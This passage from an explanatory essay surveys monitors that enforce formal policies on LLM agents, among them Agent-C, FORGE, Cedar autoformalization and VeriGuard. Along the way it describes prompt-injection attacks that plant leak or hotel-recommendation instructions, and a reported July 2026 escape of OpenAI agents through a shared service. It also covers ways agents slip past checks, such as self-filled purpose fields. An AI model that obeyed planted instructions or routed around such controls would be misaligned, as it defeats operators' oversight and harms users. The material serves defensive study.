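The paper classifies eleven real attacks in this way and finds a failure of information flow in all of them. This after-the-fact diagnosis suggests that the principles address the right problems, but the paper doesn't claim that anyone has yet built an agent that fully satisfies them.

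They also list advantages over training the model to behave. People can read and analyse an explicit policy before deployment, and they can tighten it without side effects. If the enforcement works and the rules keep their meaning, removing a permission never allows something that was previously forbidden, which retraining a model doesn't guarantee.

### The cancellation rule in first-order logic

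The airline's rule about flown flights shows how precise a policy can be. Suppose the agent has a tool that checks whether the passenger has flown any flight on a reservation. The airline wants the agent to cancel a reservation only after the tool has returned "no flights flown" for that reservation.

The monitor keeps a trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results. Let s and t stand for positions in the trace and r for a reservation. The rule is then

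∀t ∀r [ cancel(t, r) → ∃s ( s < t ∧ check(s, r) ∧ result(s) = "no flights flown" ) ]

In words, whenever the event at position t cancels reservation r, the agent must have checked r at some earlier position s and got the answer "no flights flown". "Cancel" and "check" are predicates, terms that are true or false of a thing, and a program can read directly from the log whether each is true.

Here is a trace that conforms:

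1. Check reservation AB12. Result: "no flights flown".
2. Cancel reservation AB12.

The only cancellation is at t = 2, with r = AB12. Taking s = 1 satisfies all three conditions in the bracket, so the rule holds.

This one violates the rule:

1. Check reservation AB12. Result: "no flights flown".
2. Check reservation CD34. Result: "one flight flown".
3. Cancel reservation CD34.

Now t = 3 and r = CD34. s cannot be 1 because that check was on another reservation, and it cannot be 2 because that check did not return the answer the rule requires. These are the only earlier positions, so the trace violates the rule. In practice, the monitor provisionally adds the proposed cancellation to the trace, finds the violation and refuses the call, so event 3 never happens. A looser rule requiring only that some successful check precede any cancellation would have allowed the call because of event 1.

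Even this rule has a specification gap. Suppose the agent checks AB12 at 9:00, the first flight leaves at 9:30 with the passenger on board, and the agent cancels at 10:00. The trace still conforms to the rule. The airline could require the check to be less than a minute old, or have the monitor read the flight's status when the agent cancels. Both fixes are easy and neither requires a theory of harm, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

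The wording also matters when information is missing. The rule above requires positive evidence that no flight has flown. An engineer might instead write "deny the cancellation if a flight has flown", which sounds the same in English. In some policy languages, any fact that the system cannot derive counts as false, so if a partner airline had not yet reported that a flight had flown, this version would allow the cancellation and the first would block it.

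### Agent-C and rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for rules of this kind. Its policy language includes a predicate, "Before", that translates into first-order logic with the same structure as the airline rule. If a call to one tool meets a first condition, a call to another tool that meets a second condition must have come before it. The conditions can also refer to the earlier call's output and to facts in the database. In an online shop, for example, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer it found owns that order.

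Some rules require the agent to do something later, such as closing a file it has opened. No single action violates this rule, because the agent could always close the file later. Agent-C therefore permits a call as long as some continuation of the trace could still satisfy the policy. If the agent tries to finish while the file is open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. It can't make the agent close the file, and its proof of compliance covers only sessions that end normally.

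Agent-C is also unusual in enforcing the policy while the model is still generating its output. It uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. After the model writes a tool call, and before the call runs, the solver checks whether the trace with this call added can still satisfy the policy. If it can't, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and has the model write something else. This requires the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, which commercial providers don't fully expose, so with their models Agent-C rejects the finished call and prompts again from the start. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 42% of the shop tasks with the first method and 37% with reprompting.

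Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, three times each. They report conformance, meaning agreement of the agent's actions with the formal policy, and the share of tasks that the agent completed without violating the policy. For two leading models of 2025, the averages were:

| Model and domain | Conformance, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within policy, without → with Agent-C |
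|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% → 100% | 42% → 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% → 100% | 71% → 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% → 100% | 38% → 43% |

The Agent-C evaluation also included 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which the simulated customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's reservation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a monitor carried out the forbidden action in 29% of the adversarial shop tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task.

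The 100% figures mainly confirm that the software works as designed, because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C lets through only calls that comply with the policy. The figures don't show that the policy covered everything the shop wanted. The researchers also count harm only when the agent makes a sequence of tool calls from a list they compiled by hand, so an agent that lied to a customer would be recorded as causing no harm. The gains in completed tasks are small and may come partly from how completion is defined, since an agent that reached the right result by a forbidden route counted as failing. Still, the results show that these agents can often find a permitted way to do the job when the monitor blocks a forbidden one.

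### FORGE and rules about influence

A rule that depends on what influenced an action can't be checked from the order of events alone. An email to an outside address may be harmless if it summarises a public document but a leak if it draws on a secret file. To track such influences, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built FORGE, a monitor that records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph and draws an arrow from each event to the later events it may have affected (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026).

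A graph is particularly useful when several agents work at once. A log might show that a supervisor approved a request at 10:01 and that an agent acted at 10:02, even though the approval went to a different agent. In the graph, no path leads from the approval to the action, so a rule that requires approval would block the action.

FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that computer scientists originally developed for querying databases. A policy against leaks might read, in simplified form:

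- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event is secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on a secret event.
- Deny an action if it sends data outside, is tainted and is secret.

The first two rules are recursive, so a label can travel along any number of arrows. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction, then opens a confidential file, then tries to email the supplier. The labels from the document and the file both reach the email through the graph, so FORGE blocks it without having to determine whether the model obeyed the planted instruction.

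This is a sound over-approximation of the kind Ammann asks for, but applied to influence inside the software rather than to the outside world. FORGE assumes that everything in the model's input may have affected what it wrote. An unnecessary arrow can make the monitor block too much, while a missing one would make it miss a real influence. The guarantee therefore holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are true.

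Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in several settings. In the first, a document contained instructions for an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent them in none of the trials under any of three versions of the policy, and it still delivered a legitimate internal email every time. Five trials is a small sample, but the monitor's decisions, unlike a model's, don't vary at random.

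The second test used a team of five agents that assess the side effects of drugs. The policy required the agent that queries the US drug regulator's database to get a supervisor's approval in each new session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With it they made none, because FORGE blocked the agent, which then asked for approval and tried again. The team gave the right answer in all 15 trials either way.

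On *τ²-Bench*, three models attempted 50 airline and 114 shop tasks four times each. FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. The monitor blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those. FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to decide whether to allow a call.

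The best support for the interface view comes from a case in which FORGE's policy let a coding assistant publish code only after a security scanner had passed every recent edit. The assistant wrote a search feature that passed its ordinary tests but had a flaw that would have let an attacker run commands on the database. When the assistant tried to publish the code, FORGE blocked it because no scan had followed the edit. The assistant then ran the scanner, fixed the flaw it found, and published the code. The policy specifies only the order of events and doesn't define secure code, so FORGE will still let through any flaw that the scanner misses.

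### What the monitor cannot see

When the airline's agent emails a passenger, the monitor can check that the address belongs to the person who made the booking and that the information in the email came from that person's reservation. But it can't enforce the rule "never mislead a customer".

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general difficulty a semantic gap, in which people state a policy at one level of abstraction and the monitor has to enforce it at another. Conventional software has layers that help bridge this gap. An operating system can control which files a browser writes to, and the browser, which can identify cookies, can control which website receives them. An agent turns a request in English directly into tool calls, with no layer in between where a rule about "refund advice" could naturally apply.

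Only 10 of 4,745 attacks succeeded against FORGE's best configuration on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted instructions. All ten got the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final reply to the user. This attack requires no tool call, so FORGE had nothing to check. The number is low partly because most attacks in the benchmark do need a tool. It would probably have been very different for a set of attacks aimed mainly at persuading the user.

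If a developer also sent the agent's replies through the monitor, the rule would have to distinguish a recommendation that an attacker planted from one the agent reached fairly by reading hotel reviews. Strangers write the reviews, so all of them are untrusted input. A rule that blocked every recommendation influenced by untrusted input would stop the agent from recommending hotels.

The position paper accepts this limit by restricting its claims to policy enforcement at the action boundary and setting aside deceptive behaviour within models.

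Some of what a user means can still be specified exactly. Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the largest file without naming it. FORGE works out from the directory listing which file is largest and allows only that deletion. Under a simple version of this rule, the agent could delete that file, list the directory again, and delete the file that is now largest. Palumbo and colleagues closed this loophole with a second rule that denies a deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows a different file as the largest. The same approach could work for other requests with a measurable criterion, but "delete the files I don't need" has no such criterion.

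### When labels spread to everything

Information-flow control has a further problem with language models. In an ordinary program, an engineer can follow a passport number from one variable to the next. A language model takes in all its documents together, and nobody can reliably tell which of them a given sentence came from. The safe assumption is that the output carries every label found in the input:

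label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input n)

Labels only accumulate while the earlier material stays in the agent's context. Once the agent has read one email from a stranger and one confidential record, everything it writes is labelled both untrusted and confidential, and a strict policy will stop it from sending anything out. Security researchers call this label explosion. The same trade-off made cautious models of human behaviour useless, although here it arises entirely inside the software.

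Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo. An unmonitored agent, with the user's request repeated to it as a reminder, completed 84% of ordinary tasks, compared with 33% under a strict label policy. Completion was 63% under their own policy, which checks where each argument of a call came from, so the agent can still pay into an account that the user named even after it has read a stranger's email. Both policies cut the share of successful attacks from 14% to below 1%, so the finer rules recovered much of the lost work with little loss of security.

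The position paper suggests several ways to go further. Researchers could estimate how much information an output carries about each input. They could also remove an input and see whether the agent's action changes, or study the model's internal workings to trace the influence directly. These ideas are promising, but the first two would replace a label that is certain with an estimate, and the monitor's guarantee would be only as good as that estimate. Alternatively, a person can authorise exceptions, such as allowing a particular confidential figure to go to a particular customer. This works, but it relies on the human judgement that the policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

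### The July 2026 incident as a failure of mediation

Critics also argue that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way around any monitor. This objection gained force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Developers had restricted the agents' direct internet access, but the agents got out through a shared service that they were allowed to use and that could reach the internet on their behalf.

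*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as a failure of complete mediation. The restrictions covered the agents' own connections but not the requests the service made on their behalf. The paper concludes that the monitor must also cover shared services and indirect routes, and that the incident doesn't show containment to be ineffective in principle. It admits that this coverage is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

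The reply is fair, since an escape through an unmonitored route is little evidence against the monitor. But it also makes the approach hard to refute, because after any escape somebody can say that the monitor should have covered the route the agent took. Better evidence would be a boundary that capable agents had attacked for a long time without getting through. The ping case is a smaller example of the same problem, since the designers knew about the interface but misjudged what it could do. The interface view therefore faces a version of the sceptics' problem with unknown systems, because even though the rules at the boundary can be exact, whether they cover all of it is an empirical question.

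### Vague words inside exact rules

FORGE precisely applies the rule "deny an action if it sends secret data outside", but something has to determine which data are secret. In the merger-plan test, every file came with a security classification, whereas the messages in most people's inboxes have none. The position paper notes that policies such as "do not share sensitive data" and "do not take harmful actions" depend on predicates whose meaning varies with context and which formal policy languages can't express. The monitor can combine such predicates correctly, but their meaning has to come from elsewhere.

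This happens even with the airline's rule that the customer must say "yes" before any change. FORGE's version checks for a confirmation anywhere in the earlier messages that led to the action, without tying it to a particular reservation, so a customer's yes to a seat upgrade may count as confirming a later cancellation. In Agent-C, the agent records the customer's approval by calling a tool. The "Before" rule guarantees that this call comes before the change, but an agent that misunderstood the customer, or never asked, could still make the call. Both systems enforce their predicate exactly, but the predicate is weaker than what the airline means by "confirmed".

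Palumbo and colleagues also put a language model inside a rule. They built a personal assistant from several agents, one of which dealt with the user's manager. When the manager asked whether the user was free that week, the policy allowed the reply to give times but no reasons. No list of forbidden words could capture "reasons", so the rule called a language model to judge whether the text explained why the user was busy. This check is a learned predicate, meaning that a trained model rather than a definition decides whether it is true. It rejected a first draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner, and accepted a second that gave only days and times.

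For comparison, the same assistant could share details of an unreleased product with a client only if a vice-president's approval appeared in the graph. No rewording of the reply can get around that rule. But Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverly worded reply could get past the learned predicate, and that nobody has measured its error rate under attack. When a rule relies on that predicate, FORGE guarantees only that the model approved the reply.

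General agents also need far more policies than ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions once and the user can accept them at installation. An agent may arrange a holiday and then edit a contract, and under least privilege it should have different permissions for each task. FORGE requires somebody to fix the policy before the agent starts work. An airline can spend weeks writing a few dozen rules and use them for years, but a person with a new request every hour would need rules written almost as fast as the requests.

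## The case for translating written policies into formal rules with AI

Airlines, hospitals and banks already write down many of the rules they want their staff to follow. If an AI model can translate those rules into formal policies, nobody has to work out a general theory of harm, and it matters less that few people can write Datalog. This translation is called autoformalization. Its advocates propose that a model interpret the text once, before the agent starts work, and that people audit the result. A program would then apply the rules the same way every time.

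Most developers instead put the policy in the agent's instructions, so the agent has to interpret it again in every conversation, sometimes while a customer argues for an exception. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the *τ²-Bench* airline policy as text, and in 20% of tasks it broke at least one rule that a program could have enforced. The older GPT-4o did so in 52%. A translated rule can be wrong too, but it is wrong in the same way each time, and a reviewer can find the mistake before any customer is affected.

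### How much of a written policy can become code

Hong and colleagues also went through the written policies of three agents sentence by sentence: the airline agent, an in-car voice assistant from the CAR-bench benchmark, and an assistant for electronic medical records from MedAgentBench. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent's behaviour could not fulfil. They judged that a program could enforce 74% of the remaining requirements: 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Nearly all of these needed only a simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Five, all for the medical assistant, needed rules about order or information flow.

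The requirements that resisted fell into four recurring groups:

- **Style.** The medical assistant should stay neutral and not offer medical judgement.
- **Unsupported statements.** The airline agent should tell customers only what they or the tools have supplied.
- **Procedure.** The airline agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The airline agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

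Some of these rules become enforceable if a developer changes the system or the rule. Splitting the booking agent into two stages would enforce the order of the questions. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This condition is easy to check, but it would turn away a customer who writes, "You owe me for the hotel."

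The rules to be translated also don't always exist. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. They found that 49 had no stated policy, and another 19 had only goals with undefined terms such as "unsafe". Five had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. They considered reconstructing the missing policies from the benchmarks' expected answers, but the answers often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a potential customer is worth pursuing "considering recent discussions", but to answer almost the same question when it is worded "after assessing recent discussions".

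An airline's manual is probably more consistent than a benchmark's answer key, since staff have to work from it. But where a manual contradicts itself or leaves a key word undefined, a translator has to make a decision that the institution never made.

### From a medical policy to Cedar rules

The most complete pipeline for agents comes from the company Sondera. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, start from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the written policy. They produce rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what. The pipeline has five steps:

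1. A program reads the tool descriptions and generates a schema, which lists the actions that exist and the type of each argument.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the schema along with the documents and writes candidate rules.
3. A deterministic critic checks the candidates with Cedar's own software. It rejects bad syntax, references to things missing from the schema, rules that contradict one another and rules that have no effect. The errors go back to the model, which gets up to three more attempts.
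4. A second critic, which is another language model, compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric. Its objections also go back to the first model.
5. A policy engine outside the agent checks each tool call against the finished rules. If the engine fails, it blocks the call.

The engine is a reference monitor, so no argument can stop it from enforcing a rule. Of the two critics, the deterministic one is reliable but checks only a rule's form, so it would accept a well-formed rule that forbids the wrong thing. The other checks meaning, but it can make the same kinds of mistake as the model that wrote the rules.

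One requirement is that a clinician must confirm having reviewed a patient's allergies before the agent orders a medication. The Cedar rule forbids the medication tool unless a flag for the allergy check is true. Cedar evaluates each request without any record of the conversation, so a separate program has to read the earlier messages and set the flag. That program searches the clinician's messages for a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked", "verified" or "none". The rule is exact, but it depends on a keyword search that might also match "I haven't checked".

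### What the medical test measured

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on an 88-rule policy that Hong and colleagues had prepared for MedAgentBench. Hong's team had written guardrails by hand for 23 of those rules. Mondl's team then replayed recorded agent runs through the Cedar rules to see which runs the rules would have blocked.

The recordings came from three set-ups. In the first, the agent wrote its own web requests. In the second, it had a separate tool for each type of request. The third added the handwritten guardrails to those tools. The ordinary tasks were routine clinical work. In the adversarial tasks, a user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. A "write" here means an attempt to add something to the medical record.

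| Tasks and set-up | Runs blocked | Runs blocked, of those with a write |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, web requests | 30.3% (91 of 300) | 100% (89 of 89) |
| Ordinary, separate tools | 57.7% (173 of 300) | 94.0% (79 of 84) |
| Ordinary, handwritten guardrails | 55.7% (167 of 300) | 98.8% (85 of 86) |
| Adversarial, web requests | 72.0% (36 of 50) | 100% (34 of 34) |
| Adversarial, separate tools | 82.0% (41 of 50) | 100% (33 of 33) |
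| Adversarial, handwritten guardrails | 85.7% (42 of 49) | 100% (32 of 32) |

Mondl and colleagues read these figures as evidence of coverage. By construction, no run with the handwritten guardrails broke any of the 23 rules, so anything Cedar blocked in those runs broke some other rule. These blocks do show that the pipeline encoded more of the policy than Hong and colleagues had.

The replay doesn't show that the blocks were useful. The ordinary tasks were not designed to provoke violations, yet Cedar blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that contained a write. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any write. The policy does require this, so the blocks may have been correct. But in a replay the agent cannot ask for confirmation and try again after a block, so nobody knows how much of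 the work it would have finished. A gatekeeper that refused every write would have scored 100% throughout the right-hand column. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way too often.

The comparison with 23 rules also makes handwriting look worse than it was. Hong and colleagues had set aside 31 of the 88 rules as out of scope and judged 34 of the rest enforceable. The benchmark already implemented one of those 34, and ten needed medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug, which left 23. For the Cedar rules, Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe further constraints from the program code of the handwritten guardrails, because the policy text did not contain them. By the counts in their appendix, these constraints accounted for about a third of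 all the times a rule fired.

Like FORGE, the Cedar engine cannot block talk that involves no tool call. In the last row of the table, the seven runs that Cedar let through contained no writes. The agent refused to act in five and only looked up records in the other two. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules. They cover how the agent presents itself, frames clinical reasoning, narrates what it is doing and refuses misuse.

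### What happens to vague words in translation

Mondl and colleagues published their rules, so anyone can compare them with the written policy. The policy requires retrieving only the information that is needed, and the corresponding Cedar rule bans requests for more than 50 records at a time. That number isn't in the policy. They chose it because legitimate requests in the recordings usually asked for ten records or fewer. An agent could therefore fetch 50 records it doesn't need, while a clinician who needed 60 would have to split the request.

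Another rule allows access to patient information only for patient care. The Cedar version checks that the "purpose" field of the tool call, which the agent fills in itself, contains the words "patient care". An agent collecting records for a marketing campaign would pass the check by entering that phrase, much as the airline's gatekeeper had to rely on a claim of illness.

The published files also show why rules that people can read are useful. According to their comments, an earlier version blocked every order marked "stat", meaning immediate, although the policy allows such orders when the user asks for one. Another early version listed forbidden purposes and so accepted any purpose missing from the list, such as "audit". The later rules correct both mistakes, which would have been much harder to find inside a model that had only read the policy.

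The test also calls for caution because no hospital wrote the policy. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of its rules, and Hong and colleagues sampled the other 38 from 5,138 candidates produced by an automated hazard analysis. Text written by a model may be unusually easy for a model to translate. Code4Policy, an earlier system for translating access rules, scored 99% on model-written text. On four collections of sentences from real documents, it exactly reproduced the reference rules for only 4% to 19% of the sentences. The drop is large, although the two measures differ and exact matching is strict.

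### Proving that the code meets its contract

A developer can prove something about what a translated policy does, as well as check its form. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that starts with a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". A language model then writes a Python function that decides whether to allow an action, and a set of formal constraints that the function has to satisfy.

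The system then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading. Next, it generates test cases and revises the function until they pass. Finally, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the conditions C_post will hold when it finishes. For the email rule, C_pre might be that the function has received a list of addresses, and C_post that it returns "allow" only if every address belongs to the company. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code or the constraints. Once the proof succeeds, the function runs as a monitor outside the agent.

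The proof shows that the code satisfies the constraints, but a model wrote both. If the model misunderstood "company address" to include contractors, the code and constraints could share the mistake, and the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the soundness of the verification depends on the user checking the constraints by hand. *interwhen* (2026) uses a different prover but has the same dependence. A leading model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a checker in Lean and a proof that the checker matches the specification. The proof does not establish that the specification matches the policy.

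VeriGuard also leaves the inputs to its verified function unchecked. At runtime, a language model extracts these inputs, such as the list of recipients, from the agent's activity. In an example from the instructions to the model that writes the policy, the text gives one recipient's email address but only the other's name, and the expected output contains a plausible company address for both. If the second person's real address were outside the company, the function would correctly approve the invented address, but the email could go to the real one.

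Miculicich and colleagues report that VeriGuard stopped every attack in Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks in which attackers try to hijack agents, with each of the four models they tried. The proofs may have contributed little to that result. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the first translation of the policy cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and clarifying and testing the policy cut it to zero. The formal proof came after that, so this benchmark couldn't measure any further gain from it. A proof does cover untested inputs, which may matter more against an attacker who has studied the policy.

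### When a translation counts as correct

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for a correct translation, which it calls mutual entailment. Let N be the natural-language policy and P the formal one. They should agree on every decision in every situation the deployed system can reach:

for every reachable state x and action a: N permits a in x ⇔ P permits a in x.

The gatekeeper lets through a violation when P permits something that N forbids, and it blocks legitimate work when P forbids something that N permits. The limit of 50 records makes both errors.

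A program can compute only the right-hand side of this equivalence. The left-hand side depends on N, which is written in ordinary language, so only a reader can judge what it permits. Readers disagree, so any automatic procedure that compares the two sides will sometimes be wrong. The paper therefore breaks the task into three open problems.

Grounding is the problem of tying the words in N to things the monitor can observe. The purpose field in the medical rules is badly grounded. The logic is right, but the predicate is attached to a word the agent chooses.

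Even when every predicate is settled, someone has to compare the written policy N with the formal rules P, and that comparison gives only a probable answer. The question of checkability is whether restricting how people write N or which rules P may contain can make the comparison reliable enough to be worth combining with exact enforcement.

For synthesis, the paper calls for a translator that comes with a bound on how far P can diverge from N, and that can update P as the agent's task changes. A good average benchmark score doesn't provide that bound, because it only measures how well the translator handles other people's sentences.

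Formal rules logically equivalent to the written policy N would also reproduce any mistake in N, such as the loopholes that Claude Opus 4.5 found in the airline's ban on flight changes. At best, translation can narrow the specification gap to the difference between what an institution wrote and what it wanted.

### The figure of 24.8% to 34.2%

Critics of autoformalization can cite *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, in which Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. They call specification the bottleneck and report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal language preserved the meaning of the original text. Their concern is false assurance. A verifier that works from a mistranslated rule can find no violation in an unsafe plan, and people may then trust the plan more than if nobody had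 checked it.

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence, to assess nine main claims in the field. They gave seven of them, including the translation claim, the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to be substantially different from the reported one. That claim rests on a single benchmark, which they took from another survey.

The original study, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), had models translate descriptions of simple puzzles, not policies. In the puzzles, a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles. The models translated the descriptions into PDDL, a language for stating the starting position and goal of a planning problem, and a program checked whether each translation was equivalent to the known right answer.

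The low end of the range is the score of GPT-4o, which got 24.8% right with no extra training. The high end is the score of a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which got 34.2% right after training on the task. Zuo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2. All of these models date from 2024, and today's are far stronger. In many of the errors, the models added object types that the test's puzzles didn't use, apparently because better-known versions of the same puzzles do. Checking the output against a schema would probably catch many of these errors.

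So the figure is weak evidence of how well a current model would translate an airline's refund rules. A more relevant result from the same study is that 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations described a puzzle that some plan could solve, although fewer than a quarter described the right puzzle. A deterministic critic can check only form and consistency, so it would have passed nearly all of these translations.

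### Counterexamples, reviewers and better models

Defenders of translation reply that errors matter less if people can find them before deployment, and the best recent evidence supports them. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used a model to translate 714 sentences about access to computer systems, such as which staff may read a patient's record. The model only fills in a template with the person, the action, the resource and any condition, and an ordinary program turns the template into formal rules. When they compared the rules with the sentences, without knowing which system had produced which output, they judged 95.7% faithful.

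They then added a check for meaning. A program writes each formal rule back into English, and a model judges whether the original sentence states that rule. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a human reviewer, including 26 of the 31 that had been translated wrongly. Structural checks had done much worse in an earlier test, catching only 9.2% of the errors of meaning that the team planted in correct policies, such as giving access to a patient's whole record instead of just an identifier.

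If the reviewer corrects everything the check flags, five errors remain in 714 sentences, or 0.7%. That is low for one sentence but less so for a whole policy. Suppose a policy has 57 requirements, as the medical one did after the exclusions, and errors are independent. The chance that every requirement is right is then

0.957⁵⁷ ≈ 8% without review, and 0.993⁵⁷ ≈ 67% with it.

A one-in-three chance of at least one undetected mistake may be acceptable for a library's booking system, but probably not for a hospital's prescriptions. The test also used sentences well suited to translation, since access rules name a person, an action and a resource. Even so, the enforcement system could not check conditions such as "after registration closes", so Habib and colleagues had to either keep the conditions as comments or refuse every permission that had one.

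Counterexamples are another way to find errors. A program can often compare two formal policies with each other, although nobody can compare a formal policy exactly with an English text. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a system that translates access rules into a policy language called Rego, notes that repeated runs on the same text can produce different rules that are all valid. An institution could generate several translations, search for an action that one permits and another forbids, and ask a manager which is right. A manager who cannot read Cedar can still say whether a customer who cancelled on Tuesday and rebooked on Wednesday should get a refund. The method would miss any misreading that all the translations share.

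Omissions need a separate check because a reviewer who reads only the finished rules may not notice that one is missing. Palumbo and colleagues, who allow a language model to draft FORGE's policies, check that each requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. The medical policy's limit of 50 records would pass that check because it has a rule.

Stronger models should reduce misreadings, but the method also matters. Habib and colleagues built a system that ran freely available models on a single server and made 31 errors. Their previous system used several leading commercial models and made 70 errors on the same sentences.

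Better translation helps less when an agent's tasks keep changing. A model could write a new policy for each of a personal assistant's tasks, but the user would have to audit every policy. Hong and colleagues object that relying on the model alone reintroduces the unreliability that formal rules were meant to remove, and that asking users to state a checkable policy for every task is impractical.

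A stronger model also can't find definitions of words such as "neutral", "needed" or "misleading" in a policy that doesn't define them. The translator can replace such a word with something countable, as with the 50 records, or ask the institution to write a more precise rule. It can also leave the word in the formula as a learned predicate, as with "reasons" in FORGE's policy.

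## The case for learned concepts and estimated probabilities of harm

People can often recognise an example of something they cannot define. Airline staff who read a hundred of the agent's messages might agree on most of the misleading ones without agreeing on a definition of "misleading". Researchers who favour learned concepts want to train a model on such judgements so that it learns what the word covers. A formal structure around the model then determines how its answer is used.

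The amount of formal structure varies. A model can apply a whole written policy by itself, or supply one term in a logical rule. It can also estimate a probability of harm, which the gatekeeper then compares with a fixed limit.

### A written policy applied by a model

In the simplest design, the gatekeeper is a second language model that checks each proposed action against the policy. Developers often call a policy made up of general principles a constitution. Constitutional AI uses such a text to train the agent, but a gatekeeper can apply the same text while the agent works.

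*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its interface, includes a gatekeeper of this kind. A prompted model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, it briefly explains why, and the agent proposes another from the same state.

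This design suits rules that are hard to translate, such as the airline's ban on any path to a flight change. A gatekeeper model can interpret such a rule, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as a disguised change.

The drawback is that nobody can read the specification that the gatekeeper really enforces. Let N be the written policy, h the history so far and J the model. The accepted actions are

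S = { a : J(N, h, a) = "allow" }.

S depends on J as much as on N, so an airline that upgrades to a newer model changes its rules even if the policy's text stays the same. Staff can read N and object to a sentence in it, but they have to test J to find out how it applies that sentence. Models also misapply policies, as GPT-5 did in the airline tasks. A separate checker has an easier task because it answers one question at a time and doesn't face customers pleading with it, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

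### A temporal rule with a learned predicate

A developer can limit the model's role to a single word. The rule "never send a misleading message" then becomes

∀t ∀m [ send(t, m) → ¬Misleading_θ(m, h_t) ]

Whenever the agent sends a message m at position t in the trace, the classifier must have returned "not misleading" for m, given the history h_t before that point. The predicate "send" is exact because a program can read it from the log. "Misleading" is a trained classifier with weights θ, which the airline freezes before deployment.

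The airline could build the classifier by having staff label several thousand past messages, each with its conversation and booking, and training a model to predict the labels. The model returns a score, and an engineer chooses the score above which a message counts as misleading. A lower cut-off catches more misleading messages but blocks more honest ones. The same predicate can appear in longer rules, such as one that forbids a cancellation if an earlier message about that reservation was misleading and the agent has not corrected it.

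A verifier can prove that the agent, however capable, never sends a message the classifier has flagged, provided that every message passes through the gatekeeper. But the proof is only about Misleading_θ, not about whether customers are misled, which is what the airline cares about. It puts no limit on the number of misleading messages that the classifier passes, and these messages make up the harmful side of the specification gap.

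The logic also adds very little to this rule. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecGuard* that if a predicate already sums up the final safety judgement, the specification merely repeats the classifier's conclusion. They recommend smaller facts that people can check separately. For the airline, these might be "the message states a fee", "the fee matches the database" and "the message mentions the paid upgrade". But facts that are too small depend on wording and change when someone paraphrases.

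### SpecGuard's rules for dialogue

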